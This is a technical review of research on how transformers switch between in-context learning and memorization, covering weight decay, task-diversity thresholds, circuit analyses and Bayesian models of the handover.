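The third column assumes that the MLP has learned every item equally well. From the top row to the bottom, the MLP gradually takes over from the head. As the MLP learns the labels better, a strong readout reduces the loss less, so weight decay shrinks w. The loss falls throughout, as it did in the Omniglot experiments.

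Nguyen and Reddy estimate that ICL fades when w drops to about 1, which happens when c₃ is of the same order as λ. Accuracy on new items could collapse earlier, because an MLP that has stored many labels also gives arbitrary scores to items it has never seen. If those scores are as large as the ones for stored items, they can outweigh the head once φ exceeds w. With λ = 10⁻³, φ and w are equal at about 2.9, when c₃ is still about 0.05.

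Without weight decay, w keeps growing at an ever slower rate, and the model shows no transience. Nguyen and Reddy varied the strength of weight decay on the attention layer of their full transformer and recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90 per cent after reaching 99 per cent. Stronger decay made this drop happen earlier. With very weak decay, accuracy did not fall that far before training ended, and with very strong decay, the network never reached 99 per cent.

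### Confidently wrong on the other test

The one-layer theory also predicts how the losses on the two tests are related. While the head dominates, the loss on new items that appear in the context is about e^(−w). In the IWL test, the context contains no copy of the query, so the head's sharp attention settles on whichever item happens to be most similar. That item has the correct label half the time. When it does, the loss is close to zero, and when it doesn't, the loss is about w. The average is w/2, which gives

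IWL loss ≈ −½ log(ICL loss).

For example, an ICL loss of 0.01 implies an IWL loss of about 2.3, because the network is confidently wrong on half the queries. That is far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels equal probability.

After ICL has faded, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The MLP now predicts labels with equally high confidence for stored and new items, but it gets only half of the new ones right, so the ICL loss is about −½ log(IWL loss).

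In runs of the full transformer that showed transience, the measured losses closely followed this relation. The match supports the assumption that the two circuits add their scores independently. But neither formula contains λ or the training time, so the match provides little evidence about whether weight decay causes the handover.

### Where weight decay is not the cause

The Omniglot experiments only partly agree with the one-layer theory. ICL still faded when Singh and colleagues applied weight decay to the attention layers alone, but it lasted longer when they applied it to the MLPs or the image encoder. Both results make sense if decay on the attention layers weakens the readout and decay elsewhere hinders memorization. Moderate decay on all the weights stopped ICL from fading within the training length they tested, presumably because it hindered memorization more than it weakened the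 readout. With too much decay, ICL faded again, even though the network did not learn to memorize.

However, their standard networks also lost ICL, even though they had no weight decay. The one-layer model cannot reproduce this. Nguyen and Reddy point out that it is hard to tell how regularization affects each circuit in a larger network, but that does not explain why a network with no regularization loses ICL.

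Another difficulty is that wider networks lost ICL more slowly. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained some networks on data that could be solved only by memorization, and others on data that could be solved only by using the context. Greater width consistently improved memorization but not ICL. If the circuits interacted only through the error they share, better memorization should make ICL fade sooner. Singh and colleagues suggest instead that the circuits compete for space in the residual stream, and wider networks have more of that space. Circuits that share layers could also affect each other in ways that the one-layer model leaves out.

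Singh and colleagues propose, but did not test, that memorization wins in the end because it can reach a slightly lower loss. Both solutions can answer every training sequence correctly, but the loss is also lower when the model is more confident in the correct answer. With induction, a head can never give all its attention to the matching item, so the other items keep some influence, whereas a stored label doesn't depend on the context.

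Markov chains are a clearer case because 2-Mem needs a shorter sequence than 2-Gen, which gives memorization a built-in advantage. According to Gibson and colleagues, 2-Mem comes close to its best performance after about 100 states with K = 128, while 2-Gen needs around 10,000 states to perform comparably. Training sequences have at most 256 states, so a network with a perfect induction head can still lower its loss by memorizing the chains.

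The lower loss of 2-Mem is reason enough to expect memorization to overtake induction in a network that can represent both solutions, even without weight decay. Gibson and colleagues did train with some weight decay, so it may have contributed to the switch in their experiments.

### An upper threshold nobody has reached

Gibson and colleagues measured how long the handover takes. They started the clock at the sharp drop in loss that marks the arrival of the induction head. They stopped it when the training loss fell below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor, a sure sign of memorization. Over four seeds trained on the same chains, the median delay grew as

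delay ∝ (K₂* − K)^(−γ),

with γ ≈ 2 and K₂* ≈ 7,000, apart from an offset in the fit. The formula makes the delay infinite at K₂*. Below that, the same relative increase in K matters more and more. Going from 3,500 to 3,850 chains lengthens the delay by 23 per cent, while going from 6,000 to 6,600 makes it more than six times as long.

A network that never memorizes would be strong evidence for a threshold, but no finite experiment can distinguish it from one that hasn't memorized yet. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since their networks' loss keeps falling slowly and might eventually drop below the 2-Gen level. The shape of the curve doesn't help much at low K either. Between 1,000 and 2,000 chains, the fitted law and an ordinary power law with an exponent of 0.53 both predict a 44 per cent increase in the delay, although the power law never diverges. The estimate of K₂*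 therefore depends mainly on the longest delays, which are the hardest to measure.

A second estimate comes from counting memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 below the 2-Gen predictor's. That threshold is about the size of the chance differences they found in networks trained on unlimited chains. The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and they extrapolated each curve to its final level. When K was above about 256 chains, that level was below 100 per cent and fell as K grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

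Gibson and colleagues regard 5,000 and 7,000 as consistent, and they are reasonably close for two extrapolations. But the second estimate assumes that the decline continues in a straight line. A network with room for a fixed number of chains, M, could store a share M/K, which shrinks as K grows but never reaches zero. Something else must happen for memorization to disappear completely. For example, the benefit of storing a small fraction of the chains might no longer outweigh the harm to predictions on the rest, or the chains might become too hard to tell apart.

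The delay law suggests a more direct test. If it holds, the highest K at which memorization overtakes induction within T steps of the induction head forming should approach K₂* with a gap proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling T would halve the gap. If that K instead rose well beyond 7,000 as training continued, K₂* would be an artefact of limited training time.

The regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues indirectly support a real upper threshold. Above their switching point, the network moved away from the list-based estimator with more training, whereas a network that was merely slow to memorize should have moved towards it. However, their task and network were different, and they too could train for only a limited time.

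### How the network memorizes a chain

To find out what might limit memorization, Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind 2-Mem. They removed one connection at a time, replacing the signal it carried with that signal's average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The important connections form a circuit that works in three stages:

1. Encode. The first attention layer copies the previous state to each position, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector.
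2. Pool. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The result is called a task vector, because it represents the chain that produced the sequence.
3. Decode. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one.

In symbols, if λ(s_{i−1}, s_i) is now the vector for a pair of states, the task vector after n states is

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i),

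and the prediction is a function ψ(s_n, φ_n) of the current state and the task vector. (These λ and φ have nothing to do with the weight decay and the MLP scores of the one-layer model.)

The first MLP is essential because attention can only add up separate vectors for the two states in a pair. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB are both half A and half B, so a sum of separate vectors has nearly the same average in each. But A is always followed by B in the first sequence and only half the time in the second. To preserve this difference, the network has to give the pair AB a vector that isn't the sum of a part for A and a part for B.

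Gibson and colleagues tested the role of the task vector, the output of the second attention layer, in a network trained on 128 chains. They ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain's sequence. The network then applied the second chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the first sequence. This is strong evidence that the network identifies the chain from the task vector alone.

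The team also trained linear maps to read either the chain's identity or the observed transition frequencies from the task vectors, and compared the results with those for vectors optimized to encode one or the other. When K was small enough for the width of the network, the task vectors carried more information about the chain's identity than the vectors optimized for transition frequencies did, but they never carried more information about the frequencies than the vectors optimized for identity. The task vector therefore seems to work as a label for looking up a stored chain.

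Both 2-Mem and the induction head need the first attention layer to attend to the previous state. In the second layer, 2-Mem averages over the whole sequence, while the induction head attends selectively. When the network switches from the induction head to 2-Mem, it can keep the first layer's attention pattern but must lose the second layer's selective attention.

### What limits the memorizing circuit

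Any stage of the circuit could run out of capacity. Gibson and colleagues isolated the circuit in a smaller model that receives pairs of neighbouring states directly and always averages their vectors evenly. This model can't form an induction head. For each design, they searched for the highest K at which the model's training loss was still lower than the 2-Gen predictor's.

Adding a second hidden layer to the decoder raised the limit from about 100 chains to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the encoder made almost no difference. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the number of components in the task vector when it had fewer than 100.

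The decoder matters so much because its job is far larger than the encoder's. With ten states there are only 100 possible pairs, so the encoder needs at most 100 different outputs, however many chains there are. The decoder has to produce a separate table of probabilities for every chain. Each table has 90 independent numbers, so 7,000 chains need 630,000. The second MLP in the full transformer has about 33,000 weights, and the whole network has about 91,000. Neither can store that many unrelated numbers precisely, although a rough version of each table might be enough to beat 2-Gen.

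The width of the task vector matters because the decoder has to tell the chains apart. If each component could take only three distinguishable values, two components would allow 9 combinations and ten would allow 59,049. Exponential growth with width is therefore plausible, although real task vectors also contain noise from the limited sequence length. Gibson and colleagues consider the decoder the main bottleneck.

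They call the capacity explanation of K₂* likely, and they have good reason to be cautious. Each search used training runs of 400,000 steps, so a model that memorized too slowly would look the same as one that lacked capacity. A deeper decoder might also learn faster. The small model's limit is about 100 chains when its decoder has one hidden layer, but the estimates for the full transformer, whose decoder also has one hidden layer, are in the thousands. The small model therefore helps identify which parts matter, but its limits don't apply to the full transformer.

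### The same circuit can generalize

The circuit can also work without stored chains. Suppose the task vector has 100 components, one for each possible pair of states. The encoder puts a 1 in the component for the pair it receives, and averaging then gives each pair's frequency in the sequence. In the example from the first section, state 3 occurred 20 times among 200 states and state 7 followed it 9 times. The component for "3 then 7" would be about 0.045, and the ten components that begin with 3 would add up to about 0.10. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.45, the same estimate an induction head returns.

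Gibson and colleagues found that their small model approaches the 2-Gen predictor on both training and new chains when the task vector has about 100 components or more and K is very large. At small K, the same model memorizes, even though it has enough components to record all the pair frequencies. It does so because recognizing a stored chain gives a lower training loss, and the decoder can store all the chains when there are few.

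The full transformer behaved similarly when they forced its second attention layer to average evenly, so that it could not form an induction head. All four solutions, including 2-Gen, appeared again when the residual stream had about 100 dimensions or more. Their standard network has only 64 dimensions, too few for this method, so its switch to 2-Gen depends on an induction head. In a wider network, a failure to memorize need not favour one attention pattern over another, because the same arrangement of layers can either store chains or generalize. The kinetic account of the lower threshold assumes two circuits that learn at different speeds, and it is not obvious how it would apply to a network that generalizes this way.

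### Three ranges of task diversity

For the standard network, the two thresholds divide task diversity into three ranges:

| Number of chains K | What appears after the 1-Gen plateau | What remains after very long training | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| below K₁* ≈ 94 | memorization | memorization | memorizing is faster and reaches a lower loss |
| between K₁* and K₂* | induction head | memorization | the head is faster, but memorizing reaches a lower loss |
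| above K₂*, perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 | induction head | induction head | the network can't memorize well enough to beat the head |

Learning speed determines which solution appears first, and capacity probably determines whether memorization can replace a working induction head. In the middle range, the outcome depends on when training stops. A network trained on 1,000 chains would count as generalizing if training ended soon after the head formed, but as memorizing if it ran long enough. The measured boundary between the two outcomes is therefore near K₁* in short runs, where learning speed seems to set it, and closer to K₂* in very long runs, where capacity seems to set it.

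Gibson and colleagues use this picture to reconcile Nguyen and Reddy's account with the capacity view, for which they cite Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. Linear attention is much easier to analyse than standard attention because it uses the dot products between queries and keys directly as weights, without exponentials or normalization. A limit on what a network can represent holds however long training lasts, so a capacity theory applies to the upper threshold and is compatible with the evidence that learning speed sets the lower one.

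Numbers from a theory of linear attention may not carry over to standard transformers, which use softmax attention, because the two kinds of attention can learn different methods. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained one-layer networks to classify points from labeled examples in the context. With linear attention, the network in effect took one step of gradient descent on those examples. With softmax attention, it did something similar, but it adapted the step size to the context and could also adjust how quickly an example's influence falls with distance from the query. Softmax attention did better on the harder versions of the task.

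The item-label task doesn't have the same three ranges. Stored labels and a sharp matching head both bring the loss close to zero, so memorization has no built-in advantage once the head has formed. In the one-layer model, ICL fades only if c₃ eventually falls to about λ. That depends partly on the MLP's capacity, since an MLP that can't store the labels well never gets c₃ that low. It also depends on the decay applied to the readout during training. With weaker decay, the same MLP might not get c₃ low enough for ICL to fade, even though it could store just as many labels.

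## Can the two strategies help each other?

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, memorization can only slow the matching head down. The two circuits have separate weights, and each affects the other only by reducing the error they both learn from. An induction circuit should therefore form fastest when memorization is impossible. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) report the opposite for a two-layer transformer. ICL emerged sooner when the network could also answer from stored information, apparently because the two strategies share a layer. ("Coopetition" is a game-theory term for competitors who also cooperate.)

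### One task, four tests

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs. Singh and colleagues trained it on the enlarged Omniglot set, with 12,800 character classes of 20 drawings each. Each class has its own fixed label. A sequence contains two drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing. One of the two context drawings always shows the same character as the query, so the network can answer from the context or from memory.

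Four tests separate the possible strategies. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 5, Y has label 9 and Z has label 12. If the query is X, the strategies give these answers:

| Test | Context | ICL | Stored link, limited to labels in the context | Pure memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | a guess | a guess |
| IWL | Y 9, Z 12 | wrong | wrong | 5 |
| CIWL | Y 5, Z 12 | a guess | 5 | 5 |
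| Flip | X 9, Y 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

In three of the tests, Singh and colleagues compare only the scores of the two labels in the context, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. In the IWL test, where the correct label isn't in the context, they compare the scores of all 12,800 labels, and guessing is right 0.008 per cent of the time.

A network can have both strategies at once, and the flip test is the only one that shows which is stronger. It swaps the two labels and counts the swapped label as correct. An accuracy of 100 per cent means that the context determines the answer, and 0 per cent means that the stored link does. A result of 50 per cent could come from two equally strong strategies or from a network that has learned neither.

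The network showed both strategies between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Flip accuracy peaked early in this period, then fell through 50 per cent to zero. Different initial weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern.

### What replaces in-context learning

The strategy that took over was a hybrid rather than pure memorization. Singh and colleagues call it context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The trained network had stored which label belongs to which character, but it could use this knowledge only to choose between labels in the context. It scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL test, but only 0.08 per cent on the IWL test even after training 16 times as long. Singh and colleagues took the CIWL test from the earlier study that discovered transience, so CIWL may also have replaced ICL there.

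Pure memorization may stay so weak because copying labels from the context leaves little loss to drive it. Guessing among 12,800 labels gives a loss of about 9.46, while guessing between the two in the context gives 0.69. A network that copies context labels without any matching has therefore already removed 93 per cent of the loss. The remaining loss can train the network to choose between those two labels, but it does little to train it to pick one out of 12,800.

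The second-layer heads carry out CIWL. They attend from the query to the label that went with its character in training, whichever drawing that label follows now, and copy the label to the output. When Singh and colleagues set one head's attention by hand and switched off the other heads in that layer, the network's answer almost perfectly followed the label that head attended to. A direct route from the query to the output also contributes a little. Removing it lowered accuracy on the CIWL test from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent, while removing all the heads lowered it to 62 per cent.

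On average, the heads give the correct label only about 80 per cent of their attention. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the links in overlapping form, because 12,800 links must fit into eight heads with eight dimensions each. Sharpening one head's attention improved that head's answers but often made the whole network worse. This fits the idea that the heads depend on one another's errors, but Singh and colleagues consider the evidence preliminary.

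A one-layer network learned CIWL just as well, so CIWL doesn't require a first layer, but the two-layer network relied heavily on its first layer. Removing the first layer's output from the keys of the second-layer heads lowered accuracy to 57.5 per cent, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy to 59.3 per cent. Removing it from the queries lowered accuracy only to 95.4 per cent. To explain why the network uses a layer it doesn't need, Singh and colleagues looked at how both layers changed during training.

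### The switch happens in the first layer

While ICL dominates, the network uses an ordinary induction head. First-layer heads attend from each label to the drawing before it and copy information about the drawing to the label's position. Second-layer heads then match the query against that information.

As CIWL takes over, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the label itself instead. Singh and colleagues think these heads learn to turn a label into something like a typical image of its character, although they couldn't confirm this directly. If so, the second layer can still compare the query with an image-like record at each label, but the record now comes from the weights instead of the context.

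Singh and colleagues tested this by combining layers from different stages of one training run. In one experiment, they took versions of the network saved throughout training and replaced each one's second layer and output map with those of the final version. Every version saved after the initial plateau behaved almost as it had before the swap, including those from the period when ICL dominated. The second layer of a network that had lost ICL could therefore still support ICL if the first layer came from an earlier stage.

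In the other experiment, they kept the embedding and first layer from one point in training and combined them with second layers from later points. The network's behaviour then stopped changing. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that changes in the first layer cause the switch from ICL to CIWL.

This also explains why the number of classes can slow one strategy more than the other. Attending to the previous token is a single rule that works for every class, while turning labels into images requires learning something about each label. More classes should therefore mainly slow CIWL, just as more items slow memorization in the one-layer task. Consistent with this, when the experiments used 1,600 classes instead of 12,800, ICL appeared briefly but never dominated, and when each of the 1,600 classes had only five drawings, it didn't emerge at all.

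### Does the shared layer speed up ICL?

To test whether CIWL helps ICL form, Singh and colleagues first made CIWL impossible by assigning new labels to the characters in every sequence, so that only the context could give the answer. The loss then stayed for a long time at about 0.69, the level of guessing between the two labels in the context. If the circuits were independent, the induction head would have formed at least as fast as before.

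They then trained on the same ICL-only data but fixed the second layer and output map at the final weights from the ordinary run, and the network learned quickly. The supplied weights probably helped with matching more than with copying, because a network can't reach a loss of 0.69 without already copying labels from the context.

The supplied weights came from a network that had gone through a period of ICL, which might explain why they were useful. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on CIWL-only data, where the context contained the correct label but no drawing that matched the query. They saved this network at different times and used its second layer and output map for training on ICL-only data. ICL formed only with weights saved between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences. Singh and colleagues suggest that weights saved later had become too specialized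 for CIWL.

These results show that a network can develop a second layer useful for ICL without ever learning ICL, but not that this layer forms first and ICL then takes it over. In ordinary training, ICL was present after about 3 million sequences, well before the second layer from the CIWL-only run became useful. The data differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but it seems more likely that both strategies train the shared layer at the same time.

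How the second layer was trained also matters. The final weights from the ordinary run still supported ICL, but late weights from the CIWL-only run did not. The early period of ICL, or the matching drawings that remained in the training data, must have kept the ordinary network's second layer suitable for both strategies.

CIWL can also prevent ICL. When Singh and colleagues switched an early version of the CIWL-only network to the ordinary data, ICL emerged and later faded. When they switched a later version, ICL never emerged. The kinetic account predicts this, because a complete CIWL circuit leaves little error to train an ICL circuit. The overspecialized second layer could also be the cause, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

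ICL doesn't seem to help CIWL in return. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed at almost the usual time. This is also surprising for the kinetic account, which predicts that CIWL forms faster when no induction head is reducing the error. Without ICL, more error remains for CIWL to learn from, but the shared second layer gets less training, and these two effects may have cancelled out.

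Another possibility was that the initial weights happened to contain most of an induction head already. Singh and colleagues started a new run from the same initial weights, but disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported ICL in their main run. ICL emerged only slightly later than in the main run, so it did not depend on those heads.

### A toy loss with a fast and a slow mechanism

Singh and colleagues summarize these interactions in a toy model that learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by gradient descent on the loss

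L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The starred vectors are fixed targets. The symbol ⊗ denotes the outer product, an array containing every product of one component from each vector. ‖·‖² is the sum of an array's squared entries. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues divide this sum by the number of entries.

- The vector a represents the first layer's role in ICL, and d its role in CIWL. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the second layer.
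- The first squared difference is the error of ICL and the second is the error of CIWL. They are multiplied, so either strategy can remove most of the loss.
- The constant μ₁ leaves some loss behind if the network has learned only ICL. It gives CIWL an advantage in the long run.
- The last term penalizes having both a and d, because the same first-layer heads can't fully do both jobs. The constant α sets the size of the penalty.

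In the simulations, μ₁ and α are both 0.1. If every squared norm is scaled so that a complete mechanism counts as 1, the loss has these values:

| What the model has learned | ICL error | CIWL error | Loss | Loss if μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| CIWL only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Learning starts with a plateau because each strategy needs three vectors to match their targets, and the gradient for each vector depends on how well the other two already match. The model represents cooperation by having both strategies train b and c.

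CIWL is slower because d has 160 components, while a, b and c have 20 each. Each component of a affects 400 of the 8,000 entries in a⊗b⊗c, or one in 20. Each component of d also affects 400 entries, but d⊗b⊗c has 64,000, so the share is one in 160. Because the errors are averaged over all entries, each component of d receives about an eighth of the gradient that a component of a receives.

Once ICL has formed, the factor that multiplies the CIWL error falls from 1.1 to 0.1, which reduces the slope for d another 11-fold. This is the same effect as in the one-layer theory, where a working head reduces the error that trains the MLP. But the factor never reaches zero, because μ₁ is positive.

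A simplified version of the model shows why ICL later fades. Suppose b and c have reached their targets, a has reached a fraction s of its target, and d a fraction t. The loss is then

L = ((1 − s)² + μ₁)(1 − t)² + αs²t².

With ICL complete and CIWL absent, s = 1 and t = 0. The slope with respect to t is −2μ₁, or −0.2, so t slowly rises. If s stayed at 1, t would stop rising at μ₁/(μ₁ + α) = 0.5, where the gain from improving CIWL balances the penalty for having both.

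However, once t is above zero, the penalty also pushes s down. A smaller s strengthens the push on t by raising the ICL error, and also weakens the penalty on t. The process therefore speeds up until ICL has disappeared and CIWL is complete. If μ₁ is zero, the slope with respect to t is zero at the start, and ICL stays.

In the full simulations, ICL also formed first and then faded. The timing varied across 12 random seeds, and a few runs never left the initial plateau. With μ₁ = 0, ICL formed and did not fade.

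In the simulations, CIWL also got slightly worse for a short time as ICL neared completion. Singh and colleagues then found a similar worsening in the transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that it comes from the competition between a and d but don't fully understand it. The match is encouraging because they didn't build the simulated model to produce this effect. But they chose its dimensions and constants by hand, so it can't predict when a real network will switch.

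### Making in-context learning last

According to the toy model, ICL should persist if it forms first and CIWL has no advantage in final loss. Singh and colleagues therefore looked in the data for the source of CIWL's advantage. ICL has to match the query with another drawing of the same character, which may look quite different, while CIWL matches the query with a fixed label, perhaps through a typical image of the character.

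A typical image could match the query better than another drawing of the same class. Suppose each drawing differs from its class average by independent noise with variance σ² in each component. The difference between two drawings of the same class then has variance 2σ² in each component, while the difference between a drawing and the average has variance σ². If the context contains the same drawing as the query, ICL has a perfect match and the typical image has no advantage.

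Singh and colleagues made this change to the training data. Each class still had 20 drawings, so CIWL was no easier or harder, but the relevant context drawing was now identical to the query. ICL emerged in the two-layer network and did not fade. Identical drawings may also help the induction head form faster, but an early lead wasn't enough to preserve ICL in the ordinary run.

The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs. Each sequence contained eight pairs, three of which used the same drawing as the query. ICL showed no sign of declining over about 400 million sequences, but this evidence is less decisive because ICL fades much more slowly in this network and had not disappeared even in the ordinary run.

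This result complicates the finding that variation within classes favours ICL. Variation slows memorization, which helps ICL emerge, but it also makes one drawing a poor guide to another, which later gives CIWL the advantage. Keeping the drawings identical within the context but varying them across sequences gives ICL the benefit without this drawback.

It also fits Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model, in which the context always contains an exact copy of the query and ICL fades only if weight decay shrinks the readout. Both models imply that ICL should last if it forms first, the alternative can't reach a lower loss, and weight decay doesn't weaken the circuit. Adding weight decay to the network with identical drawings would be a useful further test, because the one-layer theory predicts that strong enough decay on the attention readout would make ICL fade again, provided the network can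 still memorize.

### When can the circuits be treated as independent?

The assumption that the circuits are independent fails in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, which learned ICL more slowly when trained on it alone and could learn it faster with a second layer trained for CIWL. The assumption works much better for Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, whose MLP can store labels without using the head. Their predictions for the threshold and for the relation between the ICL and IWL losses rely on this assumption, and both fit the measurements.

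However, Nguyen and Reddy's tests could not have revealed CIWL. Their task has only two labels, and both appear in almost every context of 100 pairs. Limiting the answer to labels in the context therefore almost never rules one out, so a network using CIWL would pass their IWL test.

An attention-only network doesn't have to share its second layer between the two strategies. In the network studied by Musat and colleagues, memorization uses one direction in the weights, the direct route from the current token to the output, and the induction head uses three others. When they kept only one strategy's directions, the network could still use that strategy but not the other. When they restricted training to these four directions, the network learned in nearly the same way as it did without the restriction.

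The size of the vocabulary may explain the difference. Musat and colleagues' theory gives every token a vector at right angles to all the others, so the direct route can store all the associations without interference. A 64-dimensional network can't give 12,800 classes such vectors, and its direct route was indeed weak. The network may therefore have to store the associations in its second-layer heads. Varying the width and the number of classes together would test this explanation.

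Sharing a component doesn't necessarily speed up ICL. In Gibson and colleagues' network, trained on Markov chains, the induction head and 2-Mem share the first layer's attention pattern instead of the second layer. But above the lower threshold, the number of chains didn't affect when the head formed. If 2-Mem had helped to build it, the head should have formed sooner with fewer chains, when memorization is faster. 2-Mem probably didn't help because memorization starts with 1-Mem, which doesn't use that attention pattern, so the shared part comes too late.

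The two strategies can therefore be treated as roughly independent when memorization has its own route to the output and the induction circuit forms readily without help. They are more likely to help each other when both need the same component early in training and that component is slow to develop for ICL alone. Memorization must also be slow enough that it doesn't remove the error before the induction circuit forms.

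Cooperation would also change how the outcome depends on task diversity. In the one-layer theory, K affects the matching head only through memorization. More items slow memorization and leave the head more error to learn from, so they can only favour ICL. If memorization helps build part of the induction circuit, more items could delay that help as well as reduce the competition. ICL might then emerge fastest at an intermediate K. Singh and colleagues compared only two numbers of classes, 1,600 and 12,800, so their experiments don't settle this.

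It is also unclear how common this cooperation is. In the two-layer attention-only network, ICL emerged with learned position vectors but not with sinusoidal or rotary encoding, which Singh and colleagues suggest make previous-token heads harder to learn. Adding MLPs left the main pattern similar, but with five drawings per class, ICL faded and then returned. The team analyzed circuits mainly in the attention-only network, so the persistence of ICL in the 12-layer model doesn't show that its two strategies share a layer.

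Researchers could test for cooperation without first identifying the circuits by comparing when ICL forms in two separate training runs of the same network. One run would use a fixed set of items, with K well above the threshold, and the other would use new items at every step. If the circuits are independent, the fixed set can never make ICL form sooner, so if it does, memorization must be contributing something besides competition.

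## Does the outcome need a race between circuits to explain it?

Several theories predict memorization at low task diversity, generalization at high task diversity and transience in between, without tracing any circuit. Some are based on a tradeoff between how well each solution fits the data and how complex it is, while others predict which parts of the ideal solution a network can learn soonest.

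### Blending ideal predictors

Park and colleagues found that a weighted average of their four idealized predictors reproduces a network's output almost exactly. During training, the weight in this average shifts from one predictor to another, and they use this shift to explain transience. But they fitted the weights separately for every combination of training time and number of chains, so the method describes what happened but doesn't predict new cases.

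Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced these separate weights with a formula that has three adjustable constants. (Reddy is a coauthor, so the theory isn't strictly a rival to his own.) They use only two predictors. The memorizing predictor is optimal if each sequence comes from one of the K training tasks, and the generalizing predictor is optimal if each sequence comes from the wider distribution that supplied those tasks.

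They tested the formula on three tasks:

- **Urns.** Each of K urns holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next ball. It can compare the counts with the K known urns or rely on the counts alone.
- **Linear regression.** This is the task of Raventós and colleagues, in which the general solution is ridge regression.
- **Classification.** This is Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task with noise added to every appearance of an item, so the query no longer matches its copy exactly.

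The urn task requires only counting single states, and a one-layer transformer can learn it. No induction head forms, yet generalization still appears and then fades. This pattern therefore doesn't depend on an induction circuit, although two other circuits could still be competing.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual comparison of two hypotheses. If t is the number of training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorization is

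η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL(K) − ln 2 · (S_M^β − S_G^β).

- ΔL(K) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on training sequences minus the memorizing predictor's. It can't be negative, because no predictor does better on the training tasks than the memorizing one.
- γ t^(1−α) is the amount of evidence the network has effectively used after t steps.
- S_M and S_G are the sizes of the two predictors in bits, after compression.
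- β sets how strongly size counts against a predictor.

The constants α, β and γ are unrelated to the earlier quantities with the same names. The memorizing predictor has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) in the network's output, and the generalizing predictor has the rest. At η = 0 each has half the weight, and at η = 3 the memorizing predictor has 95 per cent.

The size term comes from algorithmic information theory, where each additional bit in a hypothesis halves its initial probability, which corresponds to β = 1. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, so Wurgaft and colleagues ran four compression programs on each predictor's code and data and took the smallest result. The memorizing predictor must include all K tasks, so its size grows with K, while the other predictor's size stays the same.

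The evidence term grows more slowly than t because networks don't learn equally from every step. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its final value as t^(−α), then sum the remaining excess loss over training, which gives a total proportional to t^(1−α). If α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many steps. Nguyen and Reddy's I_K(t) also measures training by summing the remaining error, so the Bayesian formula already contains some kinetics, but unlike their model, it uses the same measure of training progress for both solutions.

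Early in training, the size term dominates and favours generalization. Evidence for memorization then accumulates until it outweighs the size difference. This takes longer with more tasks, so at large K the network still generalizes when training stops.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of t and K and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 grids with different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions. On average, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions for regression, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for urns, and had an agreement of 0.92 with them for classification.

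These are very good fits for three constants, but the fitted constants account for a lot. Widening the MLP increased memorization, and the formula reproduces this only because the fitted β falls with width. The compressed size of a predictor doesn't depend on the network, so the formula doesn't predict which way widening the MLP should move the boundary. Faster memorization in a wider MLP would also produce the increase.

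The formula also does not describe the start of training. At t = 0 it gives nearly all the weight to the generalizing predictor, but an untrained network cannot generalize yet. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. By then the generalizing circuit has formed, at least in part, so the formula does not predict when it forms.

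### How memorization time grows

Setting η to zero gives the step at which memorization overtakes generalization:

t* = [ln 2 · (S_M^β − S_G^β) / (γ ΔL(K))]^(1/(1−α)).

As K grows, the memorizing predictor gets larger, and ΔL shrinks because a larger collection of tasks more closely resembles the distribution it was drawn from. The outer exponent in this expression magnifies both effects. If the size penalty grew as K^0.6 and α were 0.5, t* would grow as K^1.2 even with ΔL held constant. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that t* grows faster than K for the constants they fitted.

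They tested this with eight types of ball and up to 512 urns, which took 10 million training steps at the highest K. The observed times grew faster than K, and most were close to the prediction. The last two transitions departed from it because the network moved towards memorization more slowly than the formula implies.

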